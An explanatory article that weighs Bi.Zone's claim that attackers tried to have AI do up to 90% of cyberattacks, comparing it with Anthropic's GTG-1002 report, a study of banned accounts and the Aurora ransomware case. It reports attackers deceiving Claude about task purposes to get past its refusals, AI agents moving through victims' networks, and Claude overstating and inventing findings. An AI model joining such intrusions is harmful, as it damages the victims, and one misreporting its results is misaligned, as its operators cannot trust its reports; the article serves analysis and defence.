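# Bi.Zone's claim that hackers tried to have AI do up to 90% of a cyberattack

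## What did Bi.Zone say about AI in cyberattacks?

In January 2026 Oleg Skulkin, head of threat intelligence at the Russian cybersecurity company Bi.Zone, told the Russian state news agency TASS that attackers had tried to have AI perform up to 90% of the process in some cyberattacks. He added that the AI mainly made up for gaps in the attackers' knowledge and left traces that were easy to detect.

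The 90% figure sounds alarming, but the rest of Bi.Zone's remark is closer to reassuring. A reader who hears only the figure could think AI ran nearly the whole break-in. The full remark describes attackers who lacked some of the necessary skills, relied on AI to supply them, and left clumsy tracks. To judge either version, a reader needs to know roughly what the "process" of a cyberattack includes.

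### The process of an attack

In an invented example, a gang wants to extort money from a furniture maker with 200 employees. It starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works in the accounts department, which suppliers the company buys from, and which of its systems are reachable over the internet. The gang then gains first access by sending an accountant an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. When the accountant opens the attachment, a hidden program starts on one office computer. The program contacts a command server, a computer from which the gang controls infected machines and sends them more files.

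One accountant's computer is of little use to the gang by itself. The gang wants the machines that hold the designs, the order book and the backups, so it spreads from the first computer to others on the same network, a step specialists call lateral movement. This can be slow because the gang has to learn its way around an unfamiliar network. It then copies the customer files, encrypts everything it can reach so the company can't use it, and demands a ransom.

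Real attackers skip stages, repeat them or run them out of order, and professionals divide attacks much more finely than these four stages do. They usually refer to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics (what a step is for, such as keeping a foothold in a network) and techniques (the ways of doing it). In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped real attacks that involved AI onto this database, after a year of investigating such cases for the AI company Anthropic. Some of the patterns they found go against the habit of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use. That is probably a reason to be wary of summing up an attack in a single number.

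Attackers can use AI at any stage. It might write the invoice email for a gang whose members write bad business Russian, or produce part of the hidden program. An attack counts as AI-assisted if they used AI for even one such task, however small.

### Language models and agents

The AI in such cases is usually a language model, a system trained on text that can write prose and computer code on request. On its own it only produces text, so a person has to act between steps. If the furniture gang asks a language model for a script, someone in the gang still has to copy the script, run it, notice that it failed, and paste the error message back in with a request for a fix.

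An AI agent takes over much of that labour. It is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, read the results and decide its next step. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, takes each command the model writes, runs it on a real computer, and returns the output to the model as new text. The model then writes another command. The scaffolding also links one task to the next and keeps notes, since a long job can involve more text than the model can process at once. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal or gets stuck, or until a person stops it. An attack is autonomous when an AI system chooses and carries out successive steps in this way, with nobody directing each one.

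An attack can rely heavily on AI without being autonomous. The furniture gang might have a chatbot write every email and every line of code but still carry out each step itself. Skulkin's remark would fit that gang as well as one that set an agent to work and left it running overnight. The difference matters to the furniture maker because a gang that carries out each step by hand works at human speed and can attack only so many victims at a time.

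### "Tried to" and "up to"

Skulkin described what attackers tried to have AI do, which may be more than the AI did. Suppose the furniture gang gives an agent all four stages. The agent collects names, writes a convincing invoice email and gets a program running on the accountant's computer. Then it can't find its way through the network, so a member of the gang takes over and finishes the attack. The AI did perhaps half of the work, though the gang tried to have it do nearly all of it.

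The gap between what attackers try to hand over to AI and what it carries out can be even wider, because trying takes so little effort. Someone who asks for a complete break-in in a single request and is refused has tried to hand over 100% of the attack, though the AI carried out none of it. A high attempted share is therefore good evidence of what attackers want from AI, but weak evidence of what AI can do for them.

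"Up to 90%" is a maximum, and the typical share could be much lower. If attackers tried to hand AI 90% of the process in one attack and 5% in each of nine others, "up to 90%" would be correct, but the average would be 13.5%. The remark also concerned only some attacks, and most may involve no AI. Bi.Zone's *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026) puts the share of AI-assisted attacks on Russian companies in 2025 below 1%. Even if the attackers in all of those cases had aimed for 90%, the average over all attacks would be below 0.9%.

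Skulkin's 90% refers to the share of the work within a single attack. It is easy to confuse with the forecast in TASS's *Around 85% of cyberattacks in 2026 will involve AI*, which came from Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of the executive board of Sberbank, a large Russian bank. Kuznetsov was counting attacks that involve AI, so one in which AI only corrected the grammar of an email counts the same as one that an agent ran from start to finish. His forecast could be right even if AI never does more than a twentieth of the work in any attack, and Skulkin could be right about the 90% even if almost nobody uses AI.

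In this short form, Skulkin's claim lacks most of the details needed to check it. It doesn't include the number of attacks, so "some" could mean two or two hundred. It doesn't identify the victims, so readers can't ask them, and it gives no success rate. It also leaves out which models the hackers used, which matters because a public chatbot refuses many harmful requests, while an uncensored model has been altered or set up not to refuse them.

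The method behind the figure is also missing, which is the most serious gap. An analyst might have listed the tasks in one attack and counted those the attackers gave to AI. The 90% might equally be an experienced person's impression of a case, or an attacker's boast on a forum. These would deserve very different amounts of trust, and readers can't tell from the number which it was.

### What an analyst can see

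Skulkin heads the threat intelligence department, which collects and analyses evidence about attackers, their tools and their methods. Analysts examine malicious files, the emails that delivered them, the logs of the victim's computers and, when they can find one, a server that the attackers used. They compare this evidence with earlier finds and group the attacks that seem to come from the same people. Bi.Zone calls such a group a cluster, and its *Threat Zone 2025* (2025) draws on the work of a team that follows more than 100 of them.

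In a case from March 2026, Bi.Zone's analysts found the command server of Forbidden Hyena, a cluster of hacktivists, or hackers with a political cause. Bi.Zone first noticed the group in early 2025. It attacks mainly Russian government agencies, along with organisations in healthcare, energy, engineering, retail and utilities. The server held three scripts that AI had plainly written. Two helped the attackers keep access to a computer and control it remotely, and the third downloaded another tool. From their other evidence, the analysts concluded that the hacktivists meant to take covert control of the victim's machines, encrypt them and demand a ransom, much like the furniture gang.

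Skulkin also commented on this case, calling the AI tools then available to attackers "quite standard and primitive", but expected such attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated. These comments broadly agree with the January remark that the AI filled gaps and left easy traces.

It is hard to see how anyone could derive a percentage from this kind of evidence. An analyst who finds three AI-written scripts on a server can't tell from them whether the hacktivists also asked a chatbot which agencies to attack, had it draft their emails, or planned everything themselves over several weeks. Failed attempts to use AI are harder to trace, since they may never leave the attacker's own computer. To measure what attackers tried to have AI do, an analyst would need their instructions to the model or an agent's log of its own steps. Attackers sometimes leave these records on servers. Otherwise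 the company that runs the model holds them, so investigators at an AI developer, such as Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, are better placed to say how the work was split, at least for attacks that used their own company's models.

Bi.Zone's analysts also study the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. For Bi.Zone's *Dark AI* (2026), published in June, they reviewed more than 7,400 posts about AI, and the company concluded that cyberattacks could not yet be fully automated. Such posts help show what attackers hope to do, but someone who claims on a forum that AI now does 90% of the work may be exaggerating to sell something.

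### Bi.Zone and TASS as sources

Bi.Zone began in 2016 as a subsidiary of Sberbank. According to FF News, its job was to analyse cyber threats and test the bank's own security. Finextra (2018) also describes it as a Sberbank subsidiary, one that protected companies' online assets and reputations by constantly monitoring the public internet. Both sources describe the company's early years and don't establish who owns it in 2026. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned companies and people, lists LLC Safe Information Zone among Bi.Zone's legal names, and the brand name seems to be a shortened form of it. The European Union, Switzerland and Ukraine have sanctioned the company.

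Today Bi.Zone sells protection for office computers and servers, threat intelligence, and a service that monitors risks to clients outside their own networks. In September 2025 www1.ru (2025) reported that Bi.Zone had bought NANO Security, a maker of antivirus software. The purchase let Bi.Zone enter the retail market and offer companies a wider range of products in Russia, which Western suppliers had left and where Kaspersky leads. Bi.Zone also sells AI for defence. It advertises an assistant called Cubi that makes incident response up to 40% faster, and reports that 30% of the alerts and incidents in its own monitoring centre pass through some form of machine learning or AI.

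Bi.Zone earns money when its customers worry about attackers with AI, so a figure like 90% may help its sales. The claim about easy traces also suits a company that sells detection. But a company bent on frightening its customers would be unlikely to put the share of AI-assisted attacks below 1%, or to have its head of threat intelligence call the attackers' AI primitive. The commercial interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the 90%, but not much of a reason to think that Skulkin made it up.

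The range of attacks Bi.Zone can see matters more. Bi.Zone's *Your safe future* reports more than 900 protected clients and more than 1,800 completed projects, and describes the company's annual research as covering Russia and the other countries of the CIS, a group of former Soviet republics. That is a large enough base to notice changes in how attackers work in the region, but it shows much less about attacks on American hospitals or Asian banks, for example, where other groups may use other models. Like every security company, Bi.Zone can also only study attacks that somebody noticed. If a skilled group used AI and nobody found the traces, the case would be missing from Bi.Zone's files, which would make such traces look easier to find than they generally are.

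Another concern is ties to the Russian state. *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) discusses an analysis by the American think tank CNA of how relations between Russian security companies and their government changed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The analysis found that choosing a side had been very profitable for the companies. CNA looked closely at three firms, and its findings are more about Bi.Zone's market than about Bi.Zone itself. They would matter a lot if Skulkin had accused a foreign government of an attack. But Skulkin's remark was about how much work unnamed attackers gave to AI, which has no obvious political use, so state ties seem a minor concern here.

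TASS is Russia's state news agency. It publishes short reports in Russian and English that newspapers and websites can reprint, and many of them relay what one official or company expert said. Such a report is decent evidence that the person made the statement, but it adds little evidence that the statement is true unless the reporter also consulted someone else.

TASS's *Positive Technologies predicts future battle between AI hackers, cyberdefenders*, from 26 January 2026, also relies on a single expert. It relays an interview with Alexey Novikov, managing director of Positive Technologies, another Russian security company. Novikov expected attackers' and defenders' AI systems to fight each other in future, and thought the outcome would depend on the quality of their data and mathematical models and on how deeply companies had built them into their daily security work. He thought defenders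 were currently behind, especially in large corporations, which are slow to introduce anything new. He said many customers still responded to AI-driven attacks with traditional tools and manual work. Attackers had moved faster, and his example was the fake boss scam, in which criminals have used AI to imitate a manager's voice since late 2023.

Novikov also said that security specialists had begun using AI in 2025 to search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or its settings that can let an attacker in, and that the field was still experimental. Novikov expected attackers to adopt similar methods widely: "it may take months or a year, but the trend is already clear."

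Novikov implied that attackers were not yet widely using AI to find ways in, while Skulkin said the same month that some had tried to have it do up to 90% of an attack. Both can be true, partly because Skulkin did not say that the attempts had succeeded. Novikov was also describing what attackers in general would soon do, and a few may have been early. Besides, many attacks don't require a search for vulnerabilities. The furniture gang got in because an accountant opened an invoice, and a gang like that could leave the email, the scripts and most of the remaining work to AI.

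## What does it mean for AI to do 90% of an attack?

A cyberattack has no obvious total against which to measure AI's share. An analyst could count separate actions, hours of work, stages or decisions, and AI's share of the same attack can be 90% by one count and zero by another.

In this version of the furniture gang example, with invented numbers, the gang used an AI agent in all four stages. The attack involved 200 logged actions, such as opening a file, running a program or sending an email. The agent performed 180 of them and the gang's members 20. The attack took 12 working hours. The agent worked for 3 of them, and the gang spent the other 9 setting it up, reading its results, correcting its mistakes and finishing jobs it had failed at. Reconnaissance was the only stage the agent completed without help. The gang made all five decisions about whether to go ahead: with the choice of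 victim, the invoice email, the spread beyond the accountant's computer, the copying of the customer files and the encryption.

| Measure | Whole attack | AI's part | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Working hours | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Stages with some AI work | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Stages AI completed without help | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Decisions to proceed | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A journalist could truthfully report that AI did 90% of this attack, or a quarter of it.

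Counting actions tends to give AI a high share, because an agent works in many small steps. A person might describe looking through a folder of 100 documents as one job, while an agent's log may list 100 opened files. If the agent in the example had opened another 100 worthless files, its share would have risen to 93% (280 of 300 actions), but the gang would have been no closer to a ransom. Mistakes such as failed logins also count as actions, so they raise the share too.

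Counting hours has the opposite fault, because a faster agent would do the same work in less time and so get a smaller share. One fix is to estimate how long people would have needed to do the agent's part. If they would have needed 30 hours, AI replaced 30 of the 39 hours that the attack would otherwise have taken, or 77%. This is probably the most useful figure for judging how many more victims the gang can now attack, but the 30 hours would be a guess, since no person did that work.

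### A high share and a failed attack

None of these figures measures whether the attack worked. If the agent performs its 180 actions but never reaches the backups, and the furniture maker restores its files and refuses to pay, AI's share of the actions is still 90%.

The stages depend on one another, so a failure at one can stop everything after it. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each, with no second tries, its chance of completing all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real attackers get second tries, so a lot depends on whether the agent can notice a failure and recover from it.

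The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks on their own. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. The finding predates the stronger models released later in 2026, but for the systems it describes, an attack's success could depend on the small share of the work that people still did.

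### Anthropic's 80 to 90%

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. In mid-September the company detected attackers using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's language model Claude work as an agent on programming tasks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Over the next ten days the company banned the group's accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

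The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Even if "a handful" means six, that is one target in five, though Anthropic may not have been able to confirm every success.

The attackers had built software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, stored the results and moved each attack to its next stage. It connected Claude mostly to ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got it to take part by deceiving it about the purpose of the tasks.

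People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed their systems, several organisations at a time, and kept separate records for each. In one successful break-in, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the valuable systems, such as databases. It also looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code and wrote up the results. It then stopped so a person could review the findings and approve the break-in.

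Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and used them to move through the network. A person reviewed the credentials and authorised their use, particularly on sensitive systems. At one technology company, Claude then searched the databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, and a person approved the final choice of what to steal. Claude kept notes throughout, so the operators could resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

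In a shorter summary published alongside the full report, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If only decisions to proceed are counted, AI's share of this operation would be close to zero, as in the furniture gang's attack. But Claude made many smaller choices by itself, such as which system to examine next, and its share would be much higher if those were counted too.

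### Where the estimate came from

Anthropic based its figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests to Claude and the patterns of activity. It didn't publish a formula, a count of actions or a log, so nobody outside the company can redo the calculation.

The wording of the total also varies. According to the full report, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, which seems to mean the hands-on steps of the break-ins, while people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". According to the summary, AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". A campaign is broader because it also includes choosing victims, building the tools and using the stolen data.

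The pace is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. Even the lower rate is far too fast for a person, but an ordinary script repeating one step could also reach it, so speed alone doesn't show that an agent was choosing its next step. Anthropic also argues that Claude was doing more than repeating a step, because it took in far more data than it wrote out as text. This suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

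The full report also gives times for two tasks. To find and exploit a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. To extract the contents of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the total time was therefore between 86% and 99% in both examples. So the 80 to 90% figure is believable for the hands-on work, even when measured by time.

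Neither example includes the time it took to build the scaffolding. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the system. Nobody has published the number of hours, but an invented case shows how much they could matter. Suppose the scaffolding took people 300 hours to build, and each of 30 targets then took Claude 10 hours and a person half an hour. Claude would have done 95% of the work on the targets but only 49% of all the work. If the group used the same scaffolding on 300 targets instead of 30, Claude's share of all the work would rise to 87%.

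Anthropic could see what the attackers did with Claude, but it could not fully see the work they did by hand or with other software, or what the later teams did with the access. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore probably too high as a share of the whole campaign, though not necessarily as a share of the tactical work.

A count of requests would also include Claude's errors as work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

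Klein called the operation the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but also "not fully automatic", because it still needed a human operator. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The usage logs show that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein mentioned these hours as a sign of where the group was based, but they also suggest that the agent mostly ran when somebody was there to supervise it.

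### The critics

The report drew a lot of criticism within days, much of it about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects similar complaints. djnn, an offensive security specialist, wrote that little of the information was verifiable, and that a normal threat report would describe the attackers' tools and help defenders recognise them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to make them public.

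That reply answers part of the complaint. Defenders with an agreement got information they could use, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word for what happened. Indicators would also do little to settle the percentage, since a list of server addresses might confirm a break-in without showing whether a person or an agent carried it out.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done anyway, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. If Claude starts an ordinary network scanner that runs for an hour, it isn't clear whether that hour should count toward AI's share of the attack. Anthropic's published examples don't separate the AI's work from the work of the tools it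 runs.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she called the operation a hybrid, with AI working under human direction, and argued that existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient. She thought linking complex stages without human checks was still difficult, and saw the invented credentials as a sign of that. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the low number of successful break-ins, but thought the account was probably overstated.

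Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial, but he worried that the AI had largely driven the orchestration, which means deciding which tool to use next and passing results from one step to another. Anthropic had conceded much of the point that the attackers used ordinary tools, writing that their development work had gone into integration and not into new capabilities. A fixed script can run a scanner as well as Claude can, but it can't read an unfamiliar network and choose a sensible next step unless somebody has foreseen the situation.

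*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, accepts the 80 to 90% figure and says the people moved from operators to supervisors. But it calls the agent "semi-autonomous" and notes that Claude Code could not have run the operation without the custom scaffolding. This is close to Mitrokotsa's hybrid. The two descriptions disagree more about how much credit to give AI's part of the work than about what happened.

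Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, as did Meta, which released open models. The accusation is a reason to want outside checks on the figure, but it doesn't identify an error in it.

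Some also found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could have used one that no foreign company was watching. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they may have wanted to be seen. If so, the case may be less typical, since attackers who want attention might use AI more than the job requires. However, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that criminals had since taken up AI-orchestrated attacks, so the case was not isolated.

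Despite these objections, 80 to 90% remains a plausible estimate of AI's share of the hands-on work, made by Anthropic, the only company able to estimate it. The objections considerably weaken the figure as a description of the whole campaign, and some retellings claimed more than Anthropic had. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* described the case as "fully automated" and gave the 80 to 90% figure a few paragraphs later. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that 30 or more organisations had been breached, when roughly 30 had been targeted.

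### Was Skulkin talking about the same case?

Skulkin gave TASS the 90% figure about two months after Anthropic's report, which had been widely covered by then. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reported the "80-90%" figure for the business magazine Fortune the day after the report came out. As the head of a threat intelligence department, Skulkin very likely knew about the report. "Up to 90%" is also a natural way to shorten "80 to 90%".

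However, no known source links the two figures, and the rest of Skulkin's remark doesn't fit GTG-1002 well. Skulkin described attackers who used AI to make up for gaps in their knowledge, whereas Anthropic described a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group that could build its own scaffolding and tell when Claude's results were false. Skulkin also spoke of what attackers had tried to do in more than one attack, while Anthropic estimated what AI had done in a single campaign.

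The figure could instead come from Bi.Zone's own investigations. But the Forbidden Hyena case, which Bi.Zone published two months later, involved three AI-written scripts and was far from a mostly automated attack. Bi.Zone may have had other cases that it didn't publish. Skulkin may also have combined the two sources, taking the number from Anthropic's report and the description of the attackers from Bi.Zone's experience. That would explain why the parts of the remark don't quite fit together, but it is only a guess.

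How much Skulkin's remark is worth as evidence depends on where the 90% figure came from. If Skulkin was repeating Anthropic's estimate, the two figures are one piece of evidence, and their agreement isn't confirmation. If Bi.Zone had reached 90% from its own cases, that would be a second observation, from a different region and probably involving different models.

### Levels instead of a percentage

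The Russian security company Positive Technologies sorts attacks by what AI does in them. Roman Reznikov, an analyst there, set out five levels in a 2024 study:

1. AI helps a novice plan an attack by answering basic questions.
2. AI helps with particular stages, for example by writing scripts or checking code.
3. AI automates certain stages, such as gathering information about the victim.
4. AI automates a full attack.
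5. AI automates whole campaigns and finds the targets itself.

Positive Technologies kept these levels in *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026"). The company found that the main uses of AI had not changed fundamentally since 2024, though some had spread a great deal. Writing malicious code and deceptive emails with AI had become common, and in some attacks AI tools were searching for vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The company thought that even the most advanced models could not yet fully automate an attack. In realistic tests, AI tools only occasionally got further than breaking into a company's web-facing systems, and a person still had to manage them and carry out the stages they couldn't. This judgement was about the models of spring 2026, so it may be out of date.

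On this scale, the Forbidden Hyena scripts are at level 2. The furniture gang, which had AI handle 90% of the actions but none of the decisions, is at level 3. GTG-1002 is harder to place. Claude worked through nearly every stage, which is more than level 3 suggests, but people approved the important steps, so the attack wasn't fully automated. Level 4 may fit, since Reznikov's explanation of it mentions future tools that "cover most of the attack". Level 5 is clearly too high, because people chose the targets.

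A level is harder to inflate than a percentage. An agent that opens another 100 worthless files stays at the same level, because the level depends on which jobs still need a person. The level also gives defenders some idea of where the attackers' own skill limits them. But a single level doesn't reflect differences between stages, since an attack can be at level 3 in reconnaissance and level 1 in everything else. It also doesn't show whether the attack succeeded.

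The numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes levels from 0 to 5, adapted from those that engineers use for self-driving cars. At its level 2, AI helps with planning and people carry out the plan. At level 3, it can run complete attack sequences, but only in specific, well-defined situations. That is still much more than Reznikov's level 3 requires. At level 5, it handles every security task in all conditions. The paper's example of a system aiming for level 4 still relies on human judgement in complicated cases, and its developers call it semi-autonomous.

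Positive Technologies also measures how widely AI is or could be used in attacks in general, based on the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. By its 2026 count, attackers had used AI at least once in a real attack for 10% of the techniques, up from 5% in 2024. For another 26%, researchers had shown that AI could be useful, and the company thought AI might eventually be used for 62%.

The 10% doesn't contradict Skulkin's 90%, because any one attack uses only a small part of the database. If the database held 200 techniques and attackers had used AI for 20 of them, a gang whose attack needed only ten of those 20 could use AI for all ten. A count of techniques also doesn't measure how much the AI did on its own. Anthropic pointed out in its 2026 mapping study that ATT&CK has no IDs for autonomous actions, such as an AI directing an attack without human intervention. The furniture gang's attack would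 produce the same list of techniques whether its members typed every command or left the agent running overnight.

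## How much of a real attack has AI been seen to carry out?

Among attackers caught by Anthropic, many more used AI to prepare an attack than to move through a victim's network. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The people behind 574 of them (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always by writing malicious programs. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one computer to others, which is called lateral movement.

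### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigations. For each one, it summarized what the user had done with Claude, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malicious programs | 69% |
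| Obfuscation, or making code hard to read | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The figure for collecting data looks high for a late step in an attack, but it could include people who asked Claude to write a program that steals files and hadn't broken into anything.

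Anthropic chose banned accounts it knew enough about to identify the techniques, so they are not a random sample of attackers or even of the accounts it banned. They also leave out attackers who used other models and those who used Claude without being noticed. The 6.5% may also be too low, because Anthropic can ban attackers before they reach the later stages, and some attackers may have switched to other tools once they were inside.

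The table counts accounts, so it can't show how much of any attack AI carried out. A user who asked one question about lateral movement counts the same as one who had Claude spread through a network for hours. Still, if so few attackers use Claude for lateral movement, complete break-ins in which Claude does 90% of the work are probably rare.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Anthropic added them so that someone who had built working malicious software but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or was likely to.

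The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the rise. A threshold can also exaggerate a change, because a rise of a few points is enough to move accounts that were just below it. But the techniques changed in the same direction. In the second half, Anthropic recorded 12% fewer cases of developing capabilities and 8.9% more cases of looking up the user accounts on a system or network, which usually means that the attacker is already inside. Automated data theft rose by 6.2%. These shifts were modest, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

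Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may exist because Anthropic's scoring seems to give extra weight to lateral movement and similar activities.

Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total so that they weren't partly comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques was no better a predictor (r = 0.27). An unskilled attacker could therefore score as high as an expert, though the unskilled attacker's plan might still fail. The link could be stronger among attackers in general. If the most skilled ones avoided Claude or avoided getting caught, the sample would contain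 too few of them for skill to make much difference.

The most dangerous case, with the maximum score of 100, was GTG-1002, the espionage group that the 80 to 90% estimate describes. It used Claude for 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used it for about as many, and several low-risk accounts used it for more. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because of its scaffolding, which let Claude chain the stages together and make decisions along the way. Merely having an agent was common, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. One case can't prove that scaffolding generally separates the worst attackers from the rest, but it does show that a list of an attacker's techniques may not reveal how dangerous the attacker is.

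### Aurora's coding agent

Aurora, a ransomware group active since at least April 2026, encrypts companies' data and publishes information about victims who refuse its demands. One of its operators got a lot of help from Cursor, an ordinary coding assistant that can work as an agent, using it with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet.

The evidence is unusually good because the group left some of its infrastructure exposed. Gambit Security found it and could see part of what the operator and the agent had done inside the victims' networks. Another company, CloudSEK, independently obtained material from the same campaign, including plans and session notes that the operator created in Cursor.

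*Russian-speaking hackers used AI assistant for cyberattacks on companies* summarises both investigations, which came out on 27 August. Gambit followed the operator's use of Cursor against ten organisations in April and May. The operator gave the agent existing access to a network, or credentials for one, so the AI's work began after the first break-in. The agent explored the network, checked what different users were allowed to do, looked for ways to gain more access, and wrote commands and scripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* adds that the agent installed software for a private connection and attacked digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity.

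Sometimes the operator gave the agent only the final goal, and the agent proposed the next steps. At other times the operator set out a particular approach or told it to continue an earlier plan. An analyst could therefore attribute quite different percentages of the work to AI in attacks by the same operator on two victims.

Many of the agent's first attempts failed. It read the results, changed its commands and scripts, and tried again, although it didn't always reach its goal. The systems described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did worse, often failing to recover from simple errors without a person's help. But the agent still had an operator to redirect it. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* compares the records to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call".

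Reuters counted at least seven companies breached in the campaign. CloudSEK looked at a longer period, from April to July, and found attacks on more than 20 organisations in nine countries. In at least 17 cases, the operator gained interactive access to a machine or control of the whole network domain. Four victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site, but more may have suffered extortion, because a company that paid would probably not appear there.

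It is harder to say how much of that damage the AI caused. OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the case as one in which the use of AI "directly led to harm", but the explanation for that label is AI-generated. The agent certainly took part, but it started with access that somebody else had obtained, and nobody has measured how many of the break-ins the operator could have managed without it. Vali Cyber, which sells ransomware protection, says the AI sped up reconnaissance and the planning of exploitation, which would leave the encryption to the operator.

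If the furniture gang worked like this, its members would trick the accountant themselves, give the agent control of the accountant's computer, and take over again for the encryption. The agent might perform 90% of the actions in between, but it would have worked on perhaps two of the four stages. The attack would be level 3 on Reznikov's scale because AI automated certain stages.

### Ready-made attack software

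Aurora's operator adapted a tool made for programmers. By the autumn of 2026, attackers could also use free frameworks built for breaking into networks. These frameworks supply much of the supporting software that GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Security teams developed this kind of software for red teaming, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

Ready-made scaffolding can raise AI's share of the work without making the AI any better. In the earlier invented example, Claude did 49% of all the work because people had spent 300 hours building the scaffolding. If they had instead downloaded a framework and got it running in five hours, their total would have fallen from 315 hours to 20, and Claude's share would have risen to 94%.

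One such framework is CyberStrikeAI. In November the Russian security company Kaspersky published an analysis of attacks in which hackers used it against educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. According to Kaspersky, the framework played a key role and helped the attackers automate several stages, beginning with reconnaissance. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) presents the analysis as the first detailed technical one of a real attack that AI had automated. Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 a year earlier, but critics complained that it lacked technical detail. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) connects the use of CyberStrikeAI and a similar platform, ARTEX, to hackers with links to China.

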